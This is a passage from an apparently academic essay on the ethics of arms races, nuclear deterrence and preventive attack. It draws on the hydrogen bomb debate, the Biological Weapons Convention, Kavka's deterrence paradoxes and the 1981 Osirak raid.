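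People who say "they will build it anyway" may mean that the rival will build whatever we do, or only that it will build if we do. The Soviet decision of February 1950 is evidence for the second claim, because it came after Truman's announcement. Sakharov's account suggests that the Soviet Union would have built the bomb whatever the United States did. If he was right, Stalin's payoffs were those of a prisoner's dilemma, and he would have built the bomb even if the United States had trusted him and refrained. This is so even if Fermi and Rabi thought that the United States was in an assurance game, where each side prefers to refrain if the other does.

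The American government could have learned more about Stalin's intentions by making him an offer. In 1952 Vannevar Bush, the wartime science chief, urged the government to put off the first hydrogen bomb test and seek an agreement banning such tests. Such a ban would have required less trust than most agreements, since each side could probably have detected the other's large tests. The government went ahead with the test.

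### Giving up biological weapons

By the late 1960s the United States had a stock of biological weapons that included anthrax, and a large research centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the country would give up all biological weapons and limit its biological research to defence, such as vaccines. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. He did not make either decision conditional on what the Soviet Union did.

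Nixon's officials still distrusted Moscow, but they doubted that biological weapons were much use. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own troops, and the United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. The officials also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. In terms of the assurance game, they thought d was close to zero. If d is zero, refraining is at least as good as building, however likely the rival is to build. The majority on Oppenheimer's committee had made much the same argument about the Super, but the armed forces had wanted the Super far more than they wanted biological weapons.

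The decision helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand that any ban also cover chemical weapons, and in April 1972 both countries and many others signed the convention. It took effect in 1975 and forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it does not provide for inspections.

By then the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its own programme. In the early 1970s it had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that used new genetic engineering techniques to develop weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior official there who left for the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on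 contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992 and ordered it to stop.

Many people in the programme believed that the Americans were cheating too. Alibek wrote that he believed this until December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no sign of an offensive programme. The Soviet Union did have some grounds for suspicion. In 1975 a Senate inquiry revealed that the CIA had kept a small amount of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that American intelligence had used a double agent to feed Moscow false stories of a continuing biological weapons programme. If so, American intelligence was giving the Soviet Union a reason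 to build these weapons while the rest of the government was asking it to give them up. It is unclear how much this influenced Soviet leaders. Some Soviet biologists had their own reason to support the programme, because it brought money to a science that had suffered badly under Stalin.

The United States lost little by giving up biological weapons. It could no longer respond to a biological attack with the same kind of weapon, but it still had nuclear weapons. The decision also left the Soviet Union with the only large biological arsenal, and for years the United States did not realize how large it was. The worst known harm from that arsenal was to the people of Sverdlovsk, who might have faced the same danger even if the United States had kept its program.

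Nixon's decision ended one of the world's two largest biological weapons programmes and the risk of accidents and thefts from it. The decision did not persuade the Soviet Union to hold back, but it helped to produce a treaty that made the Soviet programme illegal, so other governments could demand its end once they knew about it.

Soviet leaders therefore exploited American restraint when they could have copied it, much as Sakharov thought they would have done over the hydrogen bomb. Even so, the United States could safely refrain alone, as Oppenheimer's majority had claimed about the hydrogen bomb. But the two cases differ in an important way, because the Soviet government could not frighten anyone with a biological arsenal it kept secret, whereas it could have shown off hydrogen bombs if it alone had them.

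### When both sides have good reasons

In a prisoner's dilemma, both governments can reason correctly and still end up worse off. Each can truthfully say that its rival will build the weapon regardless, and that its own citizens will be safer if it builds one too. Scientists on both sides of the hydrogen bomb race argued this way. Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* notes that Sakharov, like his American counterparts, defended his work by pointing to the danger of the other country having a monopoly. Both sides could have been right, since a monopoly might have been dangerous whichever country had it.

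But these justifications are based only on what happens to one's own side. Suppose the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma measure the same thing for both countries, so we can add them. The total is 6 if both refrain, 5 if one builds and 4 if both build. Someone who cared equally about both populations would refrain whatever the other side did. But if being the only side without the weapon meant conquest, and scored −5, the total with one builder would be −1. If one side built, she would then want the other to build as well.

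Governments have special duties to their own citizens, as Walzer argued in defending the early British raids on Germany. Fermi and Rabi thought these duties could not justify using a weapon that would wipe out whole populations. If they were right, a government could at most build the bomb to prevent its use.

The two sides' justifications are weaker in an assurance game, because each side builds only in response to an expectation that the other side shares. Building may not be wrong for a government that has good evidence of a rival programme, but that government may still be to blame for the situation if, for instance, it alarmed its rival or never offered mutual restraint. Sakharov came to judge himself in a similar way. In his memoirs, written in the 1980s, he reflected on how he could have believed that he and Stalin shared the goal of securing peace, and concluded that he had unwittingly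 created an illusory world to justify himself.

A government that builds a weapon because of a rival should also make some effort to end the race. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, suggests that a state may develop a normally forbidden weapon only if it has no better way to counter its rivals, and only to prevent a disadvantage that a rival could exploit, not merely to gain an advantage. The article also suggests that the state should work on controls while it develops the weapon, and go only as far as needed to get a ban or other limits.

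The article's example is a bullet the Russian army acquired in the 1860s, which exploded when it hit something soft. The army meant it for blowing up ammunition wagons, and the war minister thought it improper to use it on soldiers. In 1868 Russia called a conference in St Petersburg, where the participating states agreed to ban small exploding projectiles. Having the bullet gave Russia leverage, although Russia had not developed it to get it banned.

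Truman's policy met the condition about disadvantage only if Oppenheimer's majority was wrong about the value of atomic bombs. It did not meet the condition about controls, because Truman hoped for international control in general but proposed nothing about the new weapon. He would have lost little by making Stalin an offer, since theoretical work could have continued while he waited for an answer. A refusal would have given him a much stronger case for building the bomb, and if Stalin had accepted and then cheated, the Americans would probably have found out when he tested a weapon.

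States owe each other more once they have signed an agreement. Until the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, a Soviet general could say that his country had never promised to give up these weapons. After that, even a sincere belief that the Americans were cheating did not justify a secret programme. The convention allows a state to complain to the United Nations Security Council, or to withdraw with three months' notice if its supreme interests are in danger. The Soviet Union could have done either, but it would then have lost the advantage of being armed while others were not.

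States that have signed should also avoid giving each other false reasons for suspicion. If Garthoff was right, the United States failed to do this, although its fault was much smaller than the Soviet Union's. The Soviet government gave the Americans no real chance to show that they were keeping their word. Alibek changed his mind during a single trip, which his superiors could have requested at any time in the previous sixteen years.

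## Threatening nuclear retaliation to prevent an attack

Once the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, each relied on the threat of retaliation to stop the other from attacking. Kroon, in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* (1996), recalls that strategists in the 1950s conceded that a full-scale nuclear exchange would be suicidal and therefore irrational, but still wanted to threaten one.

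Most defenders of deterrence hoped that nobody would ever carry out the threat, and many agreed that doing so would be wrong. Walzer thought that threatening cities was immoral but that governments might have to do it in a permanent emergency. The American philosopher Gregory Kavka went further in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), arguing that it could be right to form a sincere intention to retaliate, even for someone who knew that retaliating would be wrong.

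### Special deterrent situations

Kavka imagines a nuclear power, N, that sees no other reliable way to stop its rival from attacking or blackmailing it. N is confident that a sincere threat will work but fears that spies or leaks would expose a bluff. N also knows that if an attack destroyed it, retaliation would be wrong. Retaliating would punish the leaders responsible, but it would also kill many millions of innocent people and set back the world's recovery, and the fallout might wipe out humanity.

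He calls this a special deterrent situation. An agent is in one if he reasonably and correctly believes that:

- to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust act, he will probably have to intend to harm innocent people if that act takes place;
- this intention would very likely prevent the act;
- both harms are very large, and the threatened harm is about as large as the one he wants to prevent, or smaller;
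- if the act took place anyway, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

The agent would have a conditional intention, which is an intention to act if a particular event occurs. Kavka expected few real cases to meet all four conditions, because bluffing usually works well enough. But strategists often claimed that nuclear deterrence required a real intention to retaliate. If they were right, the superpowers' situation may have met the conditions.

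To show that N should form the intention, Kavka assumes that people should do whatever has the highest expected utility when a very great deal is at stake. He restricts this assumption to preventing disasters, and to cases in which people will probably suffer serious injustice if the agent does anything else. The agent must also run no more than a small risk of doing something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing innocent people. Moderate deontologists can accept this restricted assumption, and so can absolutists who forbid only evil acts, not intentions to do them or small risks of doing them.

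### An illustrative calculation

To take invented numbers, suppose that an attack on N would kill 50 million people and that retaliation would kill another 50 million. Suppose also that N would certainly carry out any intention it had formed to retaliate.

| | No threat | Sincere threat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack | 10% | 1% |
| Deaths if there is an attack | 50 million | 100 million |
| Expected deaths | 5 million | 1 million |

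Forming the intention to retaliate saves an expected 4 million lives. But if the attack comes anyway, it would be wrong for N to retaliate, because that would raise the number of deaths from 50 million to 100 million.

Because retaliation doubles the number of deaths, the threat reduces expected deaths only if it cuts the chance of an attack by more than half. If retaliation would kill 100 million people, the threat still reduces expected deaths, to 1.5 million. This case fails Kavka's third condition, since retaliation would do more harm than the attack. In his later book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, he changed the condition to require only that a utilitarian assessment that accounts for probabilities substantially favour the intention. But if retaliation caused a worldwide famine that killed 2 billion people, even a 1 per cent chance of an attack would mean more than 20 million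 expected deaths, and N would do better not to make the threat.

The table leaves out accidents. If keeping missiles ready for retaliation created a 4 per cent chance of a mistaken war that killed 100 million people, it would add 4 million expected deaths and cancel the whole benefit.

Nobody knows the real probabilities. *Nuclear Intentions* (Dworkin 1985) quotes a State Department official as saying that in all the years of talk about calculated risk, "I have never seen a calculation." Kavka's later book therefore extends his assumption to cases in which nobody can calculate reliable expected utilities but some possible outcomes are enormously worse than others. The assumption is then more realistic, but it is less clear what N should do under it, because both making the threat and giving it up could end in disaster.

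### Intending what it would be wrong to do

Kavka's first paradox is that it can be right to form an intention to do what one knows would be wrong. This contradicts what he calls the wrongful intentions principle, that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows would be wrong. Philosophers rarely argue for this principle because it seems obvious. A man who plans a murder, and fails only because his victim has a fatal heart attack first, seems as bad as a murderer. If someone planning a murder changes his mind, we think he has corrected a fault.

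The principle seems to apply to conditional intentions too. Suppose a man intends to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again. If the neighbour happens to stay polite, the man is not much better than if he had killed him.

But Kavka thinks that deterrent intentions are unusual. People normally form an intention because they want to do the thing or want what will come of it. N wants to have the intention but may have no desire to carry it out. If the intention works, N's rival doesn't attack, so N never has to retaliate. In this respect N's leaders are unlike Cole, the imaginary physicist who worked on the atomic bomb because he hoped to see Berlin burn.

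Intentions usually matter because of the acts they lead to. N's intention to retaliate also influences N's rival, whether or not N ever retaliates. Kavka calls such influences the autonomous effects of an intention. The wrongful intentions principle doesn't account for them, because under it the morality of an intention depends only on the act intended. These effects are N's main reason for having the intention, so Kavka thinks the principle is least reliable in this case.

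The man with the rude neighbour could make a similar claim if he wanted only to stop the insults. His intention would still be wrong on Kavka's assumption, because preventing an insult is not worth any risk of murder. So Kavka excuses deterrent intentions only when they prevent a disaster.

### Why a good leader could not form the intention

Even if N's leader should intend to retaliate, he may not be able to form that intention. According to Kavka's second paradox, a rational and morally good person could not form it. A leader would not be good if he did not treat the moral reasons against retaliating as conclusive, and he would not be rational if he did treat them as conclusive but was disposed to retaliate anyway. A rational and good leader could promise himself that he would retaliate, but he would only be trying to form the intention, because he would know that he had no good reason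 to keep the promise. A vengeful leader would not have this difficulty. So in this situation only a flawed person can do the right thing, which conflicts with the common belief that the right act is what a good person would do.

Kavka's third paradox is that the good leader should therefore try to corrupt himself. He could hand control of the missiles to someone vengeful or to an automatic machine. If he could do neither, he might undergo re-education until he cared more about revenge than about innocent people. Kavka compares him to a lazy student who goes to a good college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits.

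The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote that nobody can justifiably sacrifice his moral integrity, because someone who does what is justified keeps it. Kavka replies that a person can also lose his virtue by justifiably beginning a process that later makes him worse.

Kavka says the leader could try to become vengeful and keep bluffing in case he failed, even if bluffing alone seems easier than corrupting himself. He also points out that real leaders may already be corrupt enough to intend retaliation, in which case the paradox is that it might be wrong for them to become better people.

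Kavka suspected that we would most admire a leader who sincerely tried to corrupt himself and failed. A leader who refused to try would seem to care too much about his own purity, and one who succeeded easily might never have been very good. Kavka did not claim to have solved these problems. He thought there was a good case for making an exception to the wrongful intentions principle, but found it much harder to accept that morality could require people to become worse.

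### The Catholic argument and its difficulties

The English philosopher Anthony Kenny kept the wrongful intentions principle and concluded that the threat is wrong. In *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), he first considers what he thinks is the strongest moral defence of deterrence, which is that a country could intend only limited strikes on military and economic targets. He accepts that some uses of nuclear weapons might be legitimate in themselves, such as a depth charge against a submarine or a warning explosion over uninhabited land. But nobody thinks that these alone would deter a superpower.

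A limited strike large enough to deter would still kill enormous numbers of civilians. In an exercise called Square Leg, the British government simulated a Soviet attack in which no bombs fell on inner London. Kenny cites an estimate that 5 million people in the London area would still have died within two months. He thinks a comparable attack on the Soviet Union and its allies would probably kill tens of millions. The Soviet Union might also respond by destroying western cities. If a defender of limited strikes answers that Soviet leaders would hold back for fear of an all-out reply, he is relying on the threat he had agreed was immoral.

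Catholic leaders at the time condemned the use of nuclear weapons on cities but did not condemn deterrence. In 1982 Pope John Paul II told the United Nations that deterrence might still be morally acceptable as a step towards progressive disarmament. In 1983 the American bishops said it was wrong to intend to kill innocent people as part of a deterrence strategy, but they accepted deterrence under strict conditions and did not ask the United States to disarm alone. That November Cardinal Basil Hume, the leading Catholic bishop in England, took a similar view and admitted it looked contradictory.

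Kenny thinks a government could consistently keep its nuclear missiles as a deterrent while being determined never to fire them. Deterrence works by giving an enemy a reason not to attack. If the enemy attacks anyway, deterrence has already failed, and retaliating cannot make it succeed. But if the government announced that it would never fire the missiles, they might no longer deter anyone. If it kept quiet, it would be threatening something it had no right to do.

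Other Christians also disagreed about using nuclear weapons. Graham Leonard, then the Anglican bishop of London, appears to have believed that even mass killing with them could be morally acceptable in a fallen world.

Someone who strictly follows the wrongful intentions principle avoids all three of Kavka's paradoxes, because a good leader would not try to form the intention to retaliate. But in the illustrative case he has to accept another 4 million expected deaths. An absolutist may accept them, as he would let the five people on the railway track die. He still has to explain why a ban on killing the innocent should extend to an intention that will probably prevent any killing.

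### If the threat is rational, is retaliation?

In a 1984 paper, the Canadian-American philosopher David Gauthier tried to resolve the conflict by arguing that if it is rational to form the intention to retaliate, it is also rational to retaliate. According to MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, Gauthier judged an intention by whether forming it was likely to serve the agent's aims, and an act by whether the intention behind it had passed that test. If N was right to expect its threat to work, it would be rational for N to retaliate even though retaliating would achieve nothing.

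In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) discusses a puzzle of Kavka's that shows the appeal of this reasoning. At midnight, a rich man who is very good at judging intentions will pay you a million dollars if he believes you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning that would make you ill for a day. He will pay whether or not you later drink it. By morning you will have no reason to drink it, and if you can foresee this, you may be unable to form the intention that would win the money. Gauthier thinks it is rational to be someone who would drink the toxin, because such people get the million dollars.

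By then he had given up this view about threats. In his new theory, it is rational to keep a commitment only if one expects to do better by keeping it than if one had never made it. Someone who drinks the toxin gets a million dollars and a day's illness, which is better than getting neither. But if N retaliates, 100 million people die, which is far worse than the 10 per cent chance of 50 million deaths that N would have faced without making a threat. So N cannot rationally retaliate, and Gauthier thinks it cannot rationally intend to.

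MacIntosh points out the odd result that people who want above all to reduce harm cannot sincerely make a threat that would reduce it, because they hate harm so much. His solution is that it would be rational for them to change their aims first, so that they would have a reason to retaliate. This resembles the self-corruption in Kavka's third paradox, although Kavka is concerned with what is good rather than what is rational.

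Gauthier's earlier view is also much harder to believe about morality than about rationality. Drinking the toxin harms only the person who committed to it, whereas retaliation would kill 50 million other people, most of whom had no part in the attack. They still have a claim not to be killed, even though threatening them was once useful.

### Lewis on the people who would retaliate

In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), the American philosopher David Lewis agreed with Kavka that in a paradoxical case it is right to form the intention to retaliate and wrong to carry it out. Lewis saw no inconsistency in this, because forming the intention and later retaliating are different acts and can deserve different verdicts.

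Lewis finds it harder to say what we should think of the people who form the intention. If the intention protects their country, the crews of missile silos and submarines are public benefactors. They are also ready to massacre millions of people for revenge, and the victims would mostly be subjects of the Soviet government who obeyed it out of fear. He thinks we can admire what is good in the crews and condemn what is evil without reaching an overall verdict, which would matter only if somebody had to send them to heaven or hell.

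But Lewis thinks real nuclear deterrence is not paradoxical. In the paradoxical case, everyone knows that retaliation would be useless. After a real attack, a president would not know how many people had survived, how many missiles the enemy had left, or what might end the war. A counterattack might destroy weapons the enemy was about to fire, but it might also provoke another attack. He thinks launching it could be right, in the sense that it was the best gamble on the evidence.

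The president and his officers could therefore intend to retaliate only if it was right, and only as much as was right. Lewis thinks this would be frightening enough to deter an attack. Even retaliation aimed only at the enemy's remaining missiles would destroy much else, and the enemy could not be sure that angry survivors would stop there. The United States had plans for massive attacks, but he points out that governments make many plans they do not intend to use. If any officers intended useless revenge, Lewis would remove them from their posts. Their intention would be dangerous and unnecessary, so forming it would have been wrong and there would be no paradox.

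Lewis is persuasive about what a president would not know, but his conclusion also depends on his view that, when the stakes are high enough, consequences decide what the president should do despite his ignorance. Many deontologists would require strong evidence before killing innocent people, so they would treat the president's ignorance as a reason not to fire. A president who agreed with them, and who intended to retaliate only if it was right, would hardly ever retaliate. Whether his threat would still work depends on what the enemy believed about him. Lewis is optimistic because he thinks the much smaller American arsenal of the late 1940s was enough to deter Stalin.

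### Is the intention wrong, or the risk?

Jeff McMahan, an American philosopher, opposed nuclear deterrence but thought many of its critics used the wrong argument. *Deterrence and Deontology* (McMahan 1985) sets out their argument in three steps. First, it would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the ways that deterrence requires a country to threaten. Second, it is wrong to intend, even conditionally, what it would be wrong to do. Third, a credible policy of deterrence requires this intention.

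McMahan asks whether the ban on intending to retaliate is absolute. If it is not, good enough consequences can override it, and defenders of deterrence will say that preventing a nuclear war is good enough. If it is absolute, keeping the peace by deterrence is as wrong as destroying cities. He doubts that even the American bishops believed this, because they allowed deterrence to continue for a time but would never have allowed the bombing of cities to continue, even temporarily.

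He also describes two countries that face the same hostile nuclear power. The leaders of Sinceria intend to retaliate if attacked. The leaders of Incertia have heard the argument from intention and have deliberately not decided whether to retaliate. Their enemy senses this and is more likely to attack them. Suppose, to add some numbers, that Sinceria has a 1 per cent chance of being attacked and would retaliate in 90 per cent of cases, so its chance of using nuclear weapons is 0.9 per cent. If Incertia has a 4 per cent chance of being attacked and would retaliate in half of cases, its chance is 2 per cent. Under the argument from intention, only Sinceria does wrong, although Incertia is more than twice as likely to commit the massacre.

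McMahan thinks this argument mistakes a sign of the danger for the danger itself. In his view, other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing something wrong, or to support a policy that carries such a risk. Citizens of a democracy who vote for deterrence allow their leaders to risk committing genocide in their name. But he accepts that this objection can be outweighed if abandoning deterrence would be much worse.

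The illustrative numbers show what a moderate would have to weigh. N's threat reduces the expected deaths at its rival's hands from 5 million to 500,000, and it adds an expected 500,000 deaths at N's own hands. If N must give extra weight, w, to the deaths it causes itself, the threat is acceptable when

w × 0.5 million < 4.5 million,

that is, when w is less than 9. Someone who thinks that killing is ten times as bad as letting people die would reject a threat that saves 4 million expected lives.

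McMahan flatly rejects the claim, which he attributes to Walzer, that a country threatens the evil of nuclear retaliation in order not to do it. A country that gave up its nuclear weapons could not use them. Deterrence may stop other countries from using theirs, but it makes it possible for the country to use its own.

### Threatening people who have done nothing

The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin argues, against McMahan, that intention is important. He compares six policies, some technically impossible, and assumes that using nuclear weapons would be wrong.

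| Policy | What happens after an attack | Dworkin's view |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The country retaliates, as it intended | Wrong |
| Bluff | The leaders have secretly decided to do nothing | Permissible |
| Retaliation machine | A machine fires the country's missiles automatically | Wrong |
| Mere possession | The leaders decide only then what to do | Doubtful |
| Autoretaliator | A device sends half of the incoming missiles to the attacker's cities | Wrong |
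| Bounce-back | A device returns half of the missiles to wherever the attacker fired them | Permissible |

Suppose that the attacker keeps its missiles near its cities, so that the autoretaliator and the bounce-back device put the same number of civilians in danger. Dworkin still sees a difference. If the attacker moved its people out of the cities, a country with an autoretaliator would have to aim at wherever they went, since its plan depends on endangering them. If the attacker moved its missiles away from the cities, a country with the bounce-back device would not need to change anything. The second country foresees the danger to civilians but does not need it, which is the distinction that the doctrine of double effect draws.

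Every day, a country that practises deterrence uses the danger to children in Moscow to control their government, even if it never fires a missile. This explains what is wrong with the intention to retaliate better than the wrongful intentions principle does.

Dworkin then asks whether the country could justify the threat to those children. It can be fair to announce that drunk drivers will pay into a fund for accident victims, including victims they did not harm. The drivers have a warning, they have no right to drive drunk, and they can avoid the payment by staying sober. A government planning an attack is in a similar position, but the children are not, because they cannot stop the attack.

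One could tell the people under threat that they will probably gain, because fear of nuclear war makes ordinary wars less likely. Dworkin replies that nobody knows whether they gain more than they risk. Even if they do, the threat is a strange favour to people who have not asked for it and have no control over those making it. He also thinks people are wronged in a special way when they are the target of harm. People accept the danger of road accidents in order to have cars, but they would not accept the same number of deaths if somebody chose the victims and killed them.

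Dworkin also answers McMahan's dilemma. Two acts can both be impermissible even if one is worse. Firing a six-chambered pistol at a baby is wrong whether the pistol holds five bullets or six. So a deontologist can condemn deterrence without treating it as equal to nuclear war. This is a good reply, but it leaves the moderate's question open. Dworkin's reason against threatening civilians still applies when the threat works, and he does not say how many lives would have to be saved to outweigh it.

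### Bluffing and not deciding

If threatening retaliation is wrong because it involves intending to retaliate, a government could try bluffing instead. McMahan imagines a head of state who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, would never do so, and can keep that secret. McMahan thinks this leader has a duty to bluff if doing so would almost certainly prevent an attack. But his officers would have to believe the threat was real, and they would intend to fire if he ordered them to. His policy is therefore still wrong under the argument from intention, even though he would never give that order.

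Dworkin replies that the officers intend only to obey orders. This is hard to accept, because a hired killer who will shoot whomever his client names also intends only to follow instructions. Dworkin would do better to say that the officers' intention is wrong but that the leader, who knows it will never be carried out, may have a good enough reason to allow it.

A more practical difficulty is that a bluff needs a single leader who can keep a secret. McMahan points out that politicians in a democracy could not campaign on a promise to bluff. Citizens who vote for deterrence are therefore voting for a sincere threat to retaliate, whatever their leader privately plans. A leader may also die or lose office, and the successor may be willing to use the missiles.

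Leaders could instead keep the weapons without deciding whether they would retaliate. Incertia did this and became more dangerous, but only because its indecision made an attack four times as likely. If the chance of an attack rose only from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent, Incertia's chance of using nuclear weapons would be 0.75 per cent, lower than Sinceria's. But if attack and retaliation would each kill 50 million people, Incertia's policy would still lead to more expected deaths, about 1.1 million compared with 950,000, because its enemy would be more likely to attack. Someone who cared most about not committing a massacre might choose Incertia's policy, while a consequentialist would choose Sinceria's.

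### Churches and governments since the Cold War

John Paul II accepted deterrence only as a step towards disarmament. Pope Francis withdrew that acceptance. In November 2017 he condemned both possessing nuclear weapons and threatening to use them, and in Hiroshima two years later he called possession immoral. In 2017 the Holy See ratified the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to threaten to use such weapons. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, Pope Leo XIV wrote that nuclear deterrence was based on fear and domination by force. A Catholic can accept both the older and the newer teaching by holding that deterrence was tolerable only while governments were using the time to disarm.

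The nuclear powers still rely on deterrence, but they differ in what they publicly threaten to do. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 said that the United States would not intentionally target civilians. The American bishops had received a similar assurance before writing their 1983 letter, but they thought it was not enough because the planned strikes would still have killed civilians out of all proportion to any good they did. Such an assurance does answer part of Dworkin's objection if American leaders would be just as satisfied with a threat that endangered no civilians.

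Britain comes closest to the policy of leaving the decision open. In its 2021 defence and foreign policy review, it said it would remain deliberately ambiguous about when and how it might use nuclear weapons. Each new prime minister also writes secret letters to the commanders of the missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A prime minister could order them not to retaliate without the enemy ever knowing, but the crews would still have to be willing to fire if ordered to.

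Russia's November 2024 doctrine allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty or territorial integrity. This threat fits Kavka's original conditions less well than N's does, because a nuclear response could do far more harm than the attack. In a November 2025 white paper, China repeated its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. That promise rules out a threat like Russia's, but China still threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which is the threat that Kavka, Kenny and the others disagreed about.

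## Attacking a rival's weapons programme before it succeeds

A government that doubts that nuclear threats will restrain its rival may try to stop the rival from getting nuclear weapons. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France and had not yet started up. Israel claimed to be using force to prevent a much greater harm that Iraq might do later, whereas George the chemist would be taking the place of a worse actor.

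### The raid on Osirak

Iraq said it wanted the reactor for research. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, the Israelis were convinced the reactor supported a secret weapons programme, and they called the raid self-defence. They also argued that they had to act before the reactor started, because bombing it afterwards might cause a meltdown. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel said it had chosen a Sunday because it expected the foreign workers to be away.

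Twelve days later, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)* condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. It noted that Iraq had belonged since 1970 to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, had testified that its inspections in Iraq were satisfactory. Israel had not joined the treaty. The resolution said that Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to inspectors. The Council's voting record shows that all fifteen members, including the United States, voted in favour. In November, the UN General Assembly's *Resolution 36/27* (1981) went further and called the raid an unprecedented act of aggression.

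### What the raid did to Iraq's programme

Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor, but it is much less clear that the attack made an Iraqi bomb less likely. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons. Iraq would also have had to cheat while inspectors were monitoring the reactor, and France could have stopped supplying fuel if it had discovered the cheating.

Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to reassess the raid thirty years later. She concluded that it triggered a secret nuclear weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Iraq turned to enriching uranium, which increases the proportion of the type of uranium that can sustain an explosion. The programme was very inefficient, but ten years after the raid Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

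So the raid may have reduced the danger at first and increased it later. To use invented figures, suppose that without the raid Iraq had a 10 per cent chance of getting a bomb within five years and a 30 per cent chance within fifteen, and that the raid changed these to 1 per cent and 50 per cent. The raid would look like a success after five years but a provocation after fifteen, so people who agree about what happened to the reactor can still disagree about whether the raid worked.

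Defenders of the raid can argue that Israel only needed a delay, because the United States and its allies drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 and UN inspectors then dismantled the secret programme. But Israel could not have known in 1981 that Iraq would start and lose that war. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, the raid also helped to create the programme that the inspectors dismantled.

Other cases do not settle the matter. Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria never rebuilt it. Such attacks are rare, as Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, so there is little evidence to generalise from. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes only that air strikes do not always achieve what the attacker wants. They may halt a programme for a while, but may also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

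### How close must the danger be?

A preemptive attack aims to stop an attack that is about to happen, while a preventive attack aims to stop one expected later. Governments often call their preventive attacks preemptive, because preemption is much easier to justify under international law and to most moral philosophers.

The usual legal standard comes from an 1837 dispute between Britain and the United States. British forces had crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Israel's raid on Osirak clearly fails this test, because the reactor was not running, any bomb was years away, and Israel had planned the attack for months.

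Michael Walzer thought that Webster's test was too strict. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, he allows a state to strike first if it faces a sufficient threat, which has three elements:

- the enemy has shown that it intends to do harm;
- it is preparing actively enough to make that intention a real danger;
- waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, would greatly increase the risk.

Walzer's main example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. Egypt had closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships and massed its army in the Sinai. Walzer thought Egypt's leaders might not have been about to attack, but that Israel was justified in striking because it could not safely stay mobilised and wait.

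Iraq's hostility to Israel was obvious in 1981, so the first element is easy to grant. The second, that Iraq was preparing an attack, is harder to establish, since Iraq had a research reactor under inspection and, on Braut-Hegghammer's account, no weapons programme. Israel's best argument concerned the third element. An Iraqi attack was not close, but Israel would soon lose its last chance to destroy the reactor without spreading radiation over Baghdad. Walzer wrote in 2002 that people sometimes defend the raid as a response to a threat that was not imminent but that Israel could deal with only by acting immediately.

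This argument lets a government attack when it is about to lose its chance to destroy the programme, even if no enemy attack is imminent, so it permits far more attacks. Almost any weapons programme becomes harder to destroy as it grows, so a government can nearly always say that its chance is about to disappear. It also has to show that the danger will be serious once the chance has gone. Some scholars doubt that it would be, and Fuhrmann quotes the political scientist John Mueller's view that the spread of nuclear weapons has had remarkably limited consequences.

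### People who have not attacked anyone yet

An attacker becomes liable to force, meaning that he loses his right not to have it used against him. The people killed in a preventive attack have not attacked anyone, and some of them might never have done so.

Jeff McMahan discussed this difficulty in a 2006 essay on preventive war. He argues that people are liable if they are morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm, and that they can be responsible before the attack starts. Suppose a man has decided to kill his neighbour, has bought the poison and is now asleep. If the neighbour can stop him only tonight, it is hard to believe she must wait until he has poured it into her coffee. He has already put her in danger by planning and preparing the murder.

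A leader who has a bomb built to attack another country resembles the poisoner, and so does a scientist who designs it knowing its purpose. But most people at a weapons plant do not, and an ordinary soldier guarding the gate may know nothing about the plan. At most, he has made himself available to help carry it out. The French civilian killed at Osirak worked on what France said was a research reactor, and nothing suggests that he had any part in a plan to attack Israel. If his death was justified at all, it was only as a side effect of preventing something much worse.

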